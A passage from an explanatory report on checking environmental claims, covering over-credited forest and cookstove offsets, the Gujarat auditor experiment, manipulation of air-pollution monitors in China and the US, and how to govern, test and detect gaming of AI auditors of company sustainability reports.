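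Its findings were more favorable to the projects than the earlier headlines. Thirty-six of the 44 projects had less clearing than the comparison forests, although for many the difference could have been due to chance. Together, the projects had still claimed 10.7 times the reduction that the evaluations supported (plausible range 5.4 to 26.5). Nine large projects accounted for much of the excess, and without them the ratio was about 4.

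Swinfield and colleagues also tested the objection about maps. Inside the projects, a European satellite dataset showed a median clearing rate of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' own maps. They couldn't make the same comparison in the reference areas, because project documents rarely report clearing there.

They then examined 17 projects that had published maps of their reference areas. These areas tended to be easier to reach than the projects and to have less forest. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time to the nearest healthcare was 25.5 hours, compared with 13.8 hours in the reference area. The researchers attributed most of the excess credits to the forecasting models and much of the rest to the choice of reference area, but the split is very uncertain with so few projects.

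Developers could still argue that outsiders had missed some local threat, such as a planned road, that put their forests at greater risk than it seemed. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain the discrepancy between claimed and actual carbon offsets*, a 2026 University of Oxford study led by Guizar-Coutiño, calculated that for many projects such a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain the gap. The study also found that some projects deserved more credits than they got.

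### Cookstoves

Efficient cookstoves earn credits by burning less wood. A simplified version of the calculation is:

credits = stoves in use × wood saved per stove × share of that wood that would not have grown back × carbon dioxide per tonne of wood

Suppose a developer hands out 10,000 stoves and claims that 90% are in use, that each saves 2 tonnes of wood a year, and that 80% of the wood would not have grown back. At 1.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood, that gives 24,480 credits. If the true figures are 50%, 1 tonne and 40%, the project has earned only 3,400. Each input is at most double its true value, but together they inflate the total about sevenfold.

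Developers often get these inputs from surveys, in which families may say what they think the developer wants to hear. In a randomised trial in India that Probst and colleagues reviewed, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households. The stoves did not significantly change how much wood families used, and 40% of those who received one kept using their old stove as well.

Developers can inflate credits this way without lying, but US authorities allege falsification in one case. In October 2024, prosecutors unsealed fraud charges against Kenneth Newcombe, former chief executive of the developer CQC Impact Investors, also known as C-Quest Capital, and Tridip Goswami, its former head of carbon accounting. Prosecutors accuse the two men of manipulating data from cookstove projects in Africa (OPIS, *US Attorneys Unseal Criminal Fraud Charges Against Former CQC Executives*). They also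 allege that the company fraudulently obtained credits worth tens of millions of dollars and an investment of over $100 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*).

The CFTC, the US commodities regulator, alleges in a civil complaint that Newcombe's scheme ran from at least 2019 to about December 2023 and gave false information to both the credit registry and outside verifiers. Verra cancelled five million of the company's credits, as Keating reported in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*. In 2026 the Climate Litigation Database still listed the criminal case, *United States v. Newcombe*, as "Indictment unsealed", which indicates an accusation but not a finding of guilt.

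Developers usually pay the verifiers, who are even easier to mislead if they never visit the project. In December 2026, The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reported that critics suspect a cookstove project in Myanmar of systematic over-crediting. The project operates in a conflict zone and relies on remote audits. The UN will review the concerns in February.

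### Digital monitoring and AI raters

Digital monitoring replaces surveys with sensors. A meter on a stove can record when a family cooks or how much fuel it uses. Probst and colleagues report that the cookstove method requiring meters had the lowest risk of over-crediting of the cookstove methods. But a meter on the new stove doesn't show whether the family still uses the old one, or how much of the wood would have grown back. The developer may also control the meter, so an auditor should visit a random sample of homes to take a second, independent measurement, called a back-check. For forests, digital monitoring mostly means satellite images, which show what happened but not the baseline, which is what would have happened without the project.

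Credit raters also try to judge the baseline. Companies such as Sylvera and BeZero Carbon grade credits for buyers, using satellite data, machine learning and human analysts to estimate how likely a credit is to represent a full tonne. Software can extract the developer's assumptions from hundreds of pages, recalculate the baseline under other methods and look for comparison forests. This helps find the worst cases, and a few large projects account for much of the excess credits. But a rater has to choose comparison forests too, and its model may contain the same mistakes that Mitchard and colleagues found.

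Nobody knows the true saving from a real project, but a rater can still test its model. It can run the model on forests that never had a project, where the correct saving is zero, or on simulated landscapes, where the programmer knows the true effect. It can also repeat each assessment with several sets of comparison forests and withhold a grade if they give opposite results.

Developers could still game a rater that passes these tests. If they learn which features its model uses to predict deforestation, they can look for forests that appear threatened on a map but that local people know nobody wants to clear.

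### Baselines from a third party

Newer rules stop developers from choosing their own reference area. Under Verra's VM0048 method and the separate ART TREES standard, the baseline starts from the average yearly clearing across a whole jurisdiction, such as a state, over the previous five or six years. According to Swinfield and colleagues, independent data providers with no direct stake in the number of credits do the analysis. This prevents a developer from using a roadside forest as the reference for a remote one, or trying several periods and keeping the best.

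The baseline is still a forecast, and clearing in jurisdictions without a programme has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. A government that expects deforestation to fall has more reason to join, and landowners who expect a programme might clear more forest before it starts. VM0048 still uses risk maps to set the baselines of individual projects, so some of the old modelling problem remains.

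These rules have had little effect in practice so far. Developers have largely stopped using the old methods, but the new ones have faced major delays and aren't fully in place, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

Swinfield and colleagues recommend going further and issuing credits only after checking what comparable forests actually lost. This wouldn't delay payment, since developers already must wait for satellite data on what happened inside the project. But someone could then game the check by damaging the comparison forests to make a project look better, a risk noted in the six-country study. An independent assessor could make that harder by spreading the comparison over thousands of small plots and choosing them only at the end.

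Developers' income would also be less certain. The developer in the example would sell 30,000 credits instead of 180,000, and would need six times the price to raise the same money for protecting the forest.

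## Who pays, appoints and runs the auditor

Most companies, like carbon project developers, choose and pay the people who check their claims. An auditor that wants more work from a client has an incentive to be lenient. Better software doesn't remove that incentive if the company still picks the vendor, supplies the data or decides who sees the result. The best evidence on this comes from India, where researchers changed who controlled the auditors of polluting factories without changing the measuring technology.

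### An experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, audit firms needed certification, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

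The regulator still thought the reports were too unreliable to act on, and the low price of audits may explain why. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the readings by visiting unannounced, typically about ten days after the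 auditor, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of it.

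| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about 5 points. Many of the false readings clustered just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The back-checks did not show this cluster, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply.

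Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so better auditors don't explain the change.

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The clear improvement was in water pollution. The size of the fall is uncertain. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

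The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

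### Which change made the difference

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would have little effect alone. If nobody checked, auditors could accept higher pay and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor might skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

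Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, while the other plants showed no such jump. However, the researchers didn't introduce the bonuses at random. That year they also reassigned auditors and used the first year's readings to show them how the scoring worked, and either step could have contributed to the jump.

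The evidence for back-checks alone is weaker. At plants in the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check, perhaps because they realised that these plants could be checked too.

Reports improved from the start of the new system, even though auditors faced no stated penalty for a bad back-check in the first year. According to the earlier deterrence calculation, a check without a penalty should have little effect, so auditors may have feared losing future work. The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

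### When monitors report automatically

A sensor that sends its readings straight to the regulator gives local officials fewer chances to change them. China tried this with its city air monitors. Local environmental bureaus used to collect the data and pass them to the central government, which judged local officials partly on the results. The government connected the monitors to a real-time reporting system in stages up to 2014.

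Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that readings of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) jumped across 123 cities when the system went live. The increase was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average reading afterwards. The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, so honest readings should have continued much as before.

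Worse air could also have caused a jump, especially as many cities switched on 1 January, during the smoggy season. Greenstone and colleagues checked satellite measurements of airborne particles and found no jump. In a separate comparison, PM10 readings stayed higher over the following year in cities that had switched than in cities that hadn't.

The results for other pollutants also suggest that officials had been under-reporting PM10. The government judged officials by an air quality index that PM10 usually determined, so they had less reason to alter other readings. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6% after automation, and sulphur dioxide readings showed no clear change.

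Some cities seem to have reported honestly all along. Of the 74 with data complete enough to study individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump. Under-reporting was more common in poorer and more polluted cities.

The new monitors may also have helped clean the air. Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that real-time monitoring led officials to take more action against local polluters and reduced pollution. The effects were stronger where officials had less scope to manipulate the data.

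Automation protects a reading from tampering only after the sensor has taken it. Officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into air samplers, and elsewhere people sprayed water near monitors to lower the particle count. China's central government responded by taking control of the stations from the cities and hiring private firms to run them.

### The operators' other contracts

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found evidence that collecting data through third parties didn't rule out manipulation by local governments, contrary to what *Does information disclosure mitigate air pollution?* assumes.

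From 2016, six firms ran the stations. The central government chose them and paid their costs, and none operated stations in its home city. But cities could buy other services from the same firms, such as monitoring in industrial zones.

The study compared each city's dealings with the firm that ran its stations to its dealings with the other five firms. In 2015, the chance of a contract in any quarter was 12.5%. After the reform, the chance of a contract with the firm that ran the city's stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five. The increase came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

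After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell by 3% to 5%, but satellite estimates for the area around the stations didn't change. If the air had become cleaner, both should have fallen. Local regulators also began to penalise factories near the monitors less often for air pollution, relative to factories farther away. Penalties for water and noise pollution didn't shift in this way.

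The satellite estimates are much less precise than ground readings, so they could miss a real improvement of a few per cent. The timing, the link to promotion and the enforcement data make manipulation the more likely explanation. But cities chose when to sign contracts, and Fisman and colleagues didn't observe anyone altering a reading. They suspect people sprayed water near the monitors, partly because the contracts made less difference in rainy periods, when spraying would add little.

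The scheme shared two features with the Gujarat experiment, since the cities neither chose their operators nor paid them for running the stations. But the cities paid them through other contracts instead. Banning such contracts would have prevented this, although Fisman and colleagues point out that a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding.

### Monitors that stop before bad air

An operator can also bias the data without altering any readings, by switching off the monitor on high-pollution days. In the United States, state and local governments run the monitors used to determine whether their own counties meet federal air quality limits. The EPA usually ignores gaps of up to a quarter of a monitor's required days.

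In September 2013, an air-quality monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days. During that time, officials closed lanes leading to the nearby George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing long traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction for the missing data. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a wider pattern.

A monitor that is off leaves no reading to check, so the researchers studied when monitors stopped. They used public pollution alerts to identify days when local governments expected bad air. The Jersey City monitor normally collected data on 88% of days, but this fell by about 29 percentage points on the day of an alert and the day before. The researchers repeated their calculation 5,000 times with random dates in place of the alerts, and only 1.4% of the trials produced a change as large as the real one over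 the week around an alert.

The same test on 1,359 monitors across the country found an unusual pattern in about 12% of them. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so many of those monitors may have been flagged by chance. But chance wouldn't explain why most of the flagged monitors were in just 14 metropolitan areas, or why they were more common in counties that were violating federal limits.

EPA officials suggested that local staff might be doing maintenance on monitors before periods of high pollution. The study can't prove intent, but the data would understate pollution either way. Mu and colleagues propose estimating each missing value from other monitors within 20 miles. For PM2.5, the finest particles that regulators track, this would fill only about 39% of the gaps.

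A stricter rule already applies to power stations in the federal acid rain programme. If a station collects less than 90% of its hourly sulphur dioxide data, the EPA can fill the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. An AI auditor could treat gaps in a factory's meter data similarly. The company would gain nothing by switching off the meter on a bad day, although an honest company with a broken meter would look worse than it was.

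### Controlling an AI auditor

Even when the auditor is an AI model, the vendor that sells it needs repeat business. If the food manufacturer can choose who checks its 20% claim, it will tend to prefer software that passes its reports, which gives vendors a reason to make their software lenient. Investors or regulators can avoid this by buying the software themselves. They should also ask what else the vendor sells to the manufacturer, because other contracts could have the same effect as those in China.

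The manufacturer could also influence the result through the data. If its staff upload the gas bills, they can leave out a factory. Even if the bills come straight from the gas supplier, the auditor should check the list of sites against another source, such as property records.

Someone also has to decide how large a discrepancy the software should flag. Suppose the manufacturer reports 80,000 tonnes but the gas supplier's records imply 90,000. The difference is 12.5% of the reported figure, so the software will flag it if the threshold is 10% but not if it is 15%. If the manufacturer can change the threshold, it can pass by raising it, without altering the report or the data. The investor or regulator should set the threshold before seeing the figures and record any later change.

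Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for AI audits than for human ones because each attempt costs so little. Suppose the software wrongly passes a false claim 10% of the time, and the manufacturer rewords and resubmits the claim after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the manufacturer has a 41% chance of a pass within five attempts and an 88% chance within 20. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but the manufacturer could also learn from each failure and improve its chances.

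A company may have good reasons to test a draft, such as catching errors before publication. It could use one version of the software for drafts. An outside party would then run the official audit once, on the final report, with a version the company can't access. If the company corrects a real mistake and asks for another audit, the auditor should publish the number of attempts and what changed between them.

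If only the audited company receives the result, it can publish a pass and hide a failure, so investors learn little from the passes they see. The vendor should register each official audit before it starts and send the result to the company and the investor or regulator at the same time.

A regulator could adapt most of the Gujarat reforms to AI auditors. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the regulator would assign vendors at random for a fixed fee. Inspectors would visit a random sample of sites to check the verdicts, and more accurate vendors would earn more. Random assignment might help less if most vendors built their products on the same model, since their products would tend to make the same mistakes. Yearly reassignment could also be wasteful if each new vendor had to learn a complicated company's accounts, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases.

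### Ratings that companies pay for

Investors pay for many ESG ratings, which makes those raters less dependent on the companies they score. Other raters charge the companies, as EcoVadis does by selling suppliers subscriptions that include an assessment. Some raters that earn most of their money from investors also sell companies the right to advertise their scores.

Research on credit ratings suggests that who pays the agency affects the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

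The EU's law on ESG raters, Regulation (EU) 2024/3005, applies from 2 July 2026. It doesn't ban raters from taking payment from the companies they rate. Raters need approval to operate in the EU, where ESMA supervises them. They must manage conflicts of interest and disclose their methods and any use of AI, including its limitations. Before first publishing a rating, they must notify the company so that it can point out factual errors. This should catch some mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to argue for a better score.

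The law prevents a single legal entity from both issuing ESG ratings and selling consulting, audits or credit ratings, but a sister company in the same group can still sell those services. Experience in China suggests this could be a weakness, because a rater might go easy on its group's valuable customers. It is too early to tell how strictly ESMA will police such conflicts.

### What assurance rules say about AI

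The assurance standard ISSA 5000 covers reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. For a company that reports by calendar year, it first applies to the report for 2027.

The standard's general rules on evidence apply to AI tools, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate for them. The assurance provider must judge whether the information it uses is relevant and reliable, and the person leading the work remains responsible for the conclusion. If the manufacturer's software calculated the 80,000 tonnes, the provider must still judge whether that figure is reliable.

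Providers must also follow ethics rules at least as demanding as the international code for accountants. The code treats selling or licensing software to a client as a possible threat to independence, because the firm could be judging its own product's output. Deloitte, which sells software for checking green claims, would have to consider this threat before giving an opinion on the report of a company that bought the software.

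Regulators of financial audits have looked more closely at how firms use AI. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on documenting AI tools, along with a review of the six largest accounting firms. The firms had procedures for approving such tools before staff used them, but they didn't formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. International auditing guidance also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when there is reason to doubt it. A firm that doesn't track its tools' mistakes will have trouble telling whether its staff are catching them.

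In 2024 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of listed companies, amended its evidence rules. When a client provides electronic information that it received from someone else, the auditor must understand where the information came from and test either whether the client changed it or the client's controls over it. The rule covers financial audits, not sustainability reports, but the food manufacturer could also alter its gas bills between downloading them and uploading them to an AI auditor.

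## Testing an AI auditor and catching gaming in use

An AI auditor can be wrong even when the right people oversee it, especially once companies have learned how it scores them. Whoever runs it should test it before use, partly by paying people to try to fool it, and then keep measuring what it misses. Misses are hard to notice because when gaming succeeds, the auditor reports fewer problems, which looks like good news.

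### Claims with known answers

Testing starts with claims the tester already knows to be true or false. Regulators' rulings supply a few. The tester can create more by planting errors in copies of reports whose figures have been confirmed by independent measurement. One copy of the food manufacturer's report might leave out a factory, another might change the starting year, and a third might drop the note about a bakery the company sold. The auditor should pass the original and fail the copies. If it reads only the report, it will probably pass the copy without the note.

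Planted errors have an advantage over the 620 claims that Kaoukis and colleagues had a language model write and label, because a measurement shows which version is true. But planted errors cover only the tricks that the tester thought of. Kaoukis and colleagues also stress the quality of an auditor's explanations, which matters because an auditor can correctly fail a doctored report for an irrelevant reason, such as untidy tables.

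The tester should put all of a company's reports either in the training data or in the test. Companies reuse their wording from year to year, so a model that had seen last year's report could score well by recognising the company.

### Topics missing from training

After a bad year for emissions, a company can fill its report with claims about water, volunteering and data protection. A model trained mostly on emissions claims then has to judge statements unlike those it learned from. *Towards Robust ESG Analysis Against Greenwashing Risks* (Ong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces A3CG, a dataset for testing how well models do this. It contains 2,004 statements from 1,679 reports by companies listed in Singapore.

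Annotators marked the sustainability topics in each statement and labelled what the company said it was doing about them. "We installed heat recovery in two bakeries" would count as implemented, and "we will install it by 2028" as planning. "Heat recovery matters to our industry" would count as indeterminate, the label for vague or evasive language. The researchers sorted the topics into ten categories, such as emissions control and waste management. In each of three rounds, they withheld three or four categories from training, then tested the models on both the withheld categories and the ones used in training.

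Braun and colleagues used the same dataset to try to make models more robust. Their method first trains a model to give similar representations to statements that share a topic and label, and to keep the order from vague to planned to done. It then trains the model on the labelling task. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some models from both studies.

| Model | Familiar topics | Withheld topics |
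|---|---|---|
| T5, a small Google model (Ong and colleagues) | 64.9 | 41.1 |
| GRACE, designed for analysing reviews | 62.0 | 47.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a few examples | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o, given a few examples | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| T5 (Braun and colleagues) | 64.5 | 44.7 |
| T5 with the new method | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3 8B with the new method | 62.3 | 41.1 |
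| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 42.9 |
| Mistral 7B with the new method | 62.1 | 40.0 |

Ong and colleagues trained ten models on the labelled statements, and nine of them lost between 14 and 24 points on topics withheld from training. Much of the loss came from failing to detect the new topics at all, even ones as obvious as "carbon emissions".

The general-purpose models' scores barely changed. These models had never trained on the familiar categories, so they had no advantage to lose. Their steady scores therefore don't show that they would resist a company that adapts. The models date from 2024, and one from late 2026 would probably score higher on both kinds of topic.

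The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. Models trained on the dataset made errors over grammar, for instance when a sentence left out the verb that said what the company had done. The general-purpose models had more trouble with hedging. They read tentative language as a firm plan, credited companies with actions that the text attributed to nobody, and treated plans that depended on a future event as finished. A company that wants to sound active without committing itself would write this way. The tester should therefore take clear statements, make them gradually vaguer, and check that the auditor's label changes too.

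Braun and colleagues' method raised T5's score on withheld topics by more than 4 points. Of the five larger models they also tested, it improved four on familiar topics but made four worse on withheld ones, although the paper's text says that results on withheld topics did not degrade. The paper describes a trade-off that would explain the drop, since a model that learns rigid relationships between statements can do poorly on statements that don't fit them. The results also depended heavily on the training settings. Anyone choosing between the two versions of Llama by their scores on familiar topics would pick the one that does slightly worse on withheld topics.

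A3CG tests only part of the problem, because the researchers chose which topics to withhold and no company rewrote anything in response to a score. The labels are also based only on a statement's wording, so "we installed heat recovery" counts as implemented even if the company never installed it.

### Paying people to fool the auditor

The tester can next ask a team to get false claims past the auditor. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, a single rewrite closed about four fifths of the gap between ordinary companies and climate leaders. A real company could look at its score and try again, so the team should see the score after each attempt. The team should also be free to hide text or leave out a site, as long as the company's conduct stays the same. The most useful result is the average cost of getting a false claim passed, which the tester can use as the cost of faking when working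 out how often to check.

The most realistic test of this kind involved phone users in Kenya, not companies. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) used an app to record the phone activity of 1,557 people. They first paid participants to change one habit at a time, to learn how hard each was to fake. Participants could change their outgoing calls and texts more easily than their incoming ones, and the average length of their calls more easily than how much the length varied.

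The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Telling people how the rule worked made standard models 23% less accurate on average. A model that gave less weight to easily changed habits lost only about 8% of its accuracy. An AI auditor's designer could run a similar experiment by paying report writers to raise one part of the score at a time.

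The team should attack every kind of evidence that the auditor uses. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested detectors after rewriting automated accounts' posts to match people's use of links, hashtags and capital letters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score of a detector that read the posts fell from 0.842 to 0.785. A detector that used only the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981, but the rewriting couldn't have affected it because it never read the posts. Testing its robustness would have required faking the behaviour.

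Wen and Guo tested their detector of exaggerated AI claims against a wider range of tricks. Adding uninformative diagrams to a report helped companies little, because their patents, hiring and computing records stayed the same. Dummy patents and adverts for jobs the company doesn't intend to fill are a more serious threat, since they corrupt the records the detector uses to check the text. Wen and Guo conclude that a company with enough resources can eventually evade any fixed detector.

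### Signs of gaming in the results

Once the auditor is in use, nobody knows the right answers in advance, but gaming can leave patterns in the results, such as a cluster of scores just above the pass mark. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points out that companies that game a rule tend to end up at its boundary, because a company that is faking has no reason to aim for more than a bare pass.

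Suppose the pass mark is 70, and earlier results suggest that about 40 companies should score 68 or 69 and about 40 should score 70 or 71. If the auditor finds 22 just below the mark and 58 just above it, about 18 companies have probably moved up. Accusing all 58 of gaming would be wrong in at least two thirds of cases, because about 40 would have scored 70 or 71 anyway. Even the other 18 may be honest, since a company just short of the mark has good reason to fix a real problem and then stop. To tell whether they gamed their scores, the auditor needs new measurements from companies near the mark, like the back-checks in Gujarat. A smooth spread of scores doesn't rule out gaming, because companies may aim for a safety margin or not know where the mark is.

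Another warning sign is text that improves while measurements don't. Rewriting a report costs less than replacing ovens, so gaming should show up in the text score first. The auditor can compare each company's text score with its gas deliveries, but the pattern across all companies is more informative. If companies with higher text scores used to cut emissions faster than others and no longer do, the score has probably stopped being useful.

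This comparison can also raise false alarms. A new reporting rule could improve every company's text in the same year, and ovens installed in December will hardly affect that year's gas use. Comparing companies subject to the same rules, and waiting another year, would remove many of these. But measurements too imprecise to detect a 5% cut can't show that a company failed to make one.

Data can also go missing when it would make a company look bad. If a factory's meter usually fails on 2% of days but fails on 15% of the factory's busiest days, someone may be switching it off. But equipment also breaks more often when a plant is running hard, and a sale or new software can interrupt the records. The auditor should ask for the repair log and check whether similar meters at other companies fail under the same conditions.

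Running several such tests produces many false alarms. If each of three tests wrongly flags 5% of honest companies, and the errors are independent, about 14% of honest companies will fail at least one. A failed test is therefore a better reason to investigate a company than to judge it guilty.

### Re-auditing claims that passed

Suppose an AI auditor checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It catches 80 of the false claims and wrongly flags 90 true ones, for 170 flags in total. Then companies adapt, and it catches only 40 of the 100 false claims while still wrongly flagging 90 true ones. Flags fall to 130, which looks as if companies are making fewer false claims, but the number of false claims that pass has risen from 20 to 60.

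The flags would look much the same if conduct really had improved. Suppose companies had cut their emissions enough to make half of the false claims true, and the auditor was as accurate as before. It would catch 40 of the 50 remaining false claims and wrongly flag about 95 of the 950 true ones, for a total of about 135 flags.

| | At first | After gaming | After real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
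| False claims | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| False claims caught | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Total flags | 170 | 130 | 135 |
| False claims that pass | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| False claims expected in 300 re-audits | 7 | 21 | 3 |

To detect the gaming, someone has to re-audit a random sample of the claims that passed, because the number of false claims changes only among those. Investigating every flagged claim would turn up 40 false ones with or without gaming. A sample of 300 passed claims would contain about 7 false ones at first and about 21 after gaming. About 95% of such samples would contain between 3 and 11 at first and between 14 and 28 after gaming, so the two cases would rarely be confused. A sample of 50 would contain about 1 at first and about 3 after gaming, which are too close to tell apart reliably.

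The re-audit must use better evidence than the original audit, such as site visits or records obtained directly from the gas supplier, because software that rereads the same reports would probably pass the same claims again. If the re-audit misses a fifth of the false claims it checks, it will find about 17 instead of 21, so the number it finds is a minimum.

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), already works this way. It targets suspicious returns for audit, and has also examined a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used data from these random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit.

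Auditing only the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the error to 6.1%. The money recovered fell to $41.3 million, but that difference could be due to chance.

Random audits burden honest people. In the simulation, 53% of fully random audits found nothing significant to correct, compared with 37% of audits targeting the highest predicted underpayments. Critics have objected to this burden, and the IRS has been shrinking its random sample.

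Henderson and colleagues propose giving every tax return some chance of an audit, with a higher chance for riskier ones, and weighting the results to compensate. In the example, suppose 200 of the 870 claims that passed after gaming had scores close to the pass mark. The auditor could recheck half of those and a tenth of the other 670, or 167 claims. Each false claim found near the mark would count as 2, and each one found elsewhere would count as 10. The estimated total would be right on average but would vary more, because a single discovery could add 10. In the tax simulation, the best version of this approach recovered $41.5 million. Its estimates were off by 0.4% on average but varied about twice as much as those from fully random audits.

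### Publishing the scoring rule

The EU requires ESG raters to disclose their methods, including their models and key assumptions, according to Arendt's *Regulation on ESG rating providers*. The detailed disclosure standards came out on 28 July 2026 but apply from 2 July, Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports. In Britain, raters won't need authorisation until June 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026). The EU law exempts ratings that a financial firm produces only for its own use, so many investors with AI auditors can still choose whether to disclose their methods.

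The case for secrecy is that companies can learn from a published rule what to fake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula used to decide who qualified for a benefits programme. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

But when a scoring rule is secret, some companies can usually learn more about it than others. A consultant who has seen dozens of companies' scores can work out much of the rule and sell that knowledge, while a small supplier has only its own score to go on. Secrecy also prevents an honest company that fails from knowing what to improve or challenging a mistake.

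Secrecy can even make the auditor less accurate. In the earlier example, the auditor set the cut-off at $40 million to admit only companies that start above $30 million. A deserving company that starts at $33 million has to know this to pass. If it guesses that the cut-off is $37 million, it will stop there and fail. Ghalme and colleagues call the overall loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when people respond to a guessed rule − error rate when they respond to the real rule

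A simulation of gaming used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper, with each applicant guessing the hidden rule from other applicants' results. Hiding the rule instead of publishing it raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few results, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Applicants with few connections did worst because they had fewer results to learn from. Hiding the rule can also reduce errors, when wrong guesses hurt more cheats than honest applicants.

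*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who guess the current rule from past ones. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the number of the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give each rule relative to the one that replaced it. If γ is 0.9, the decision-maker makes about ten times as many mistakes. This is a worst-case result, so the increase would probably be much smaller for most auditors.

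Secrecy can hide an auditor's own faults, as it did at the IRS, which keeps its selection rules confidential to prevent manipulation. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't record race. Much of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-income workers, and differences in underreported tax didn't explain it. A large part came from a decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax. To work this out, the researchers needed confidential data on about 148 million returns and nearly 72,000 random audits.

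Cost was also a factor. Auditing a claimant with no business income cost about $29, compared with $385 for one with business income, according to SIEPR's *IRS disproportionately audits Black taxpayers*. An AI auditor that tries to catch as many false claims as possible could similarly focus on small suppliers, whose errors are cheap to find, and neglect the few companies that misreport the most tonnes.

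An auditor that relies on evidence that is hard to fake, such as the gas supplier's delivery records, can safely be more open. It can publish what it counts, its pass mark and why each company failed, with little risk of helping companies cheat. It should still keep secret which claims and sites it will re-audit, because companies could prepare for those checks.

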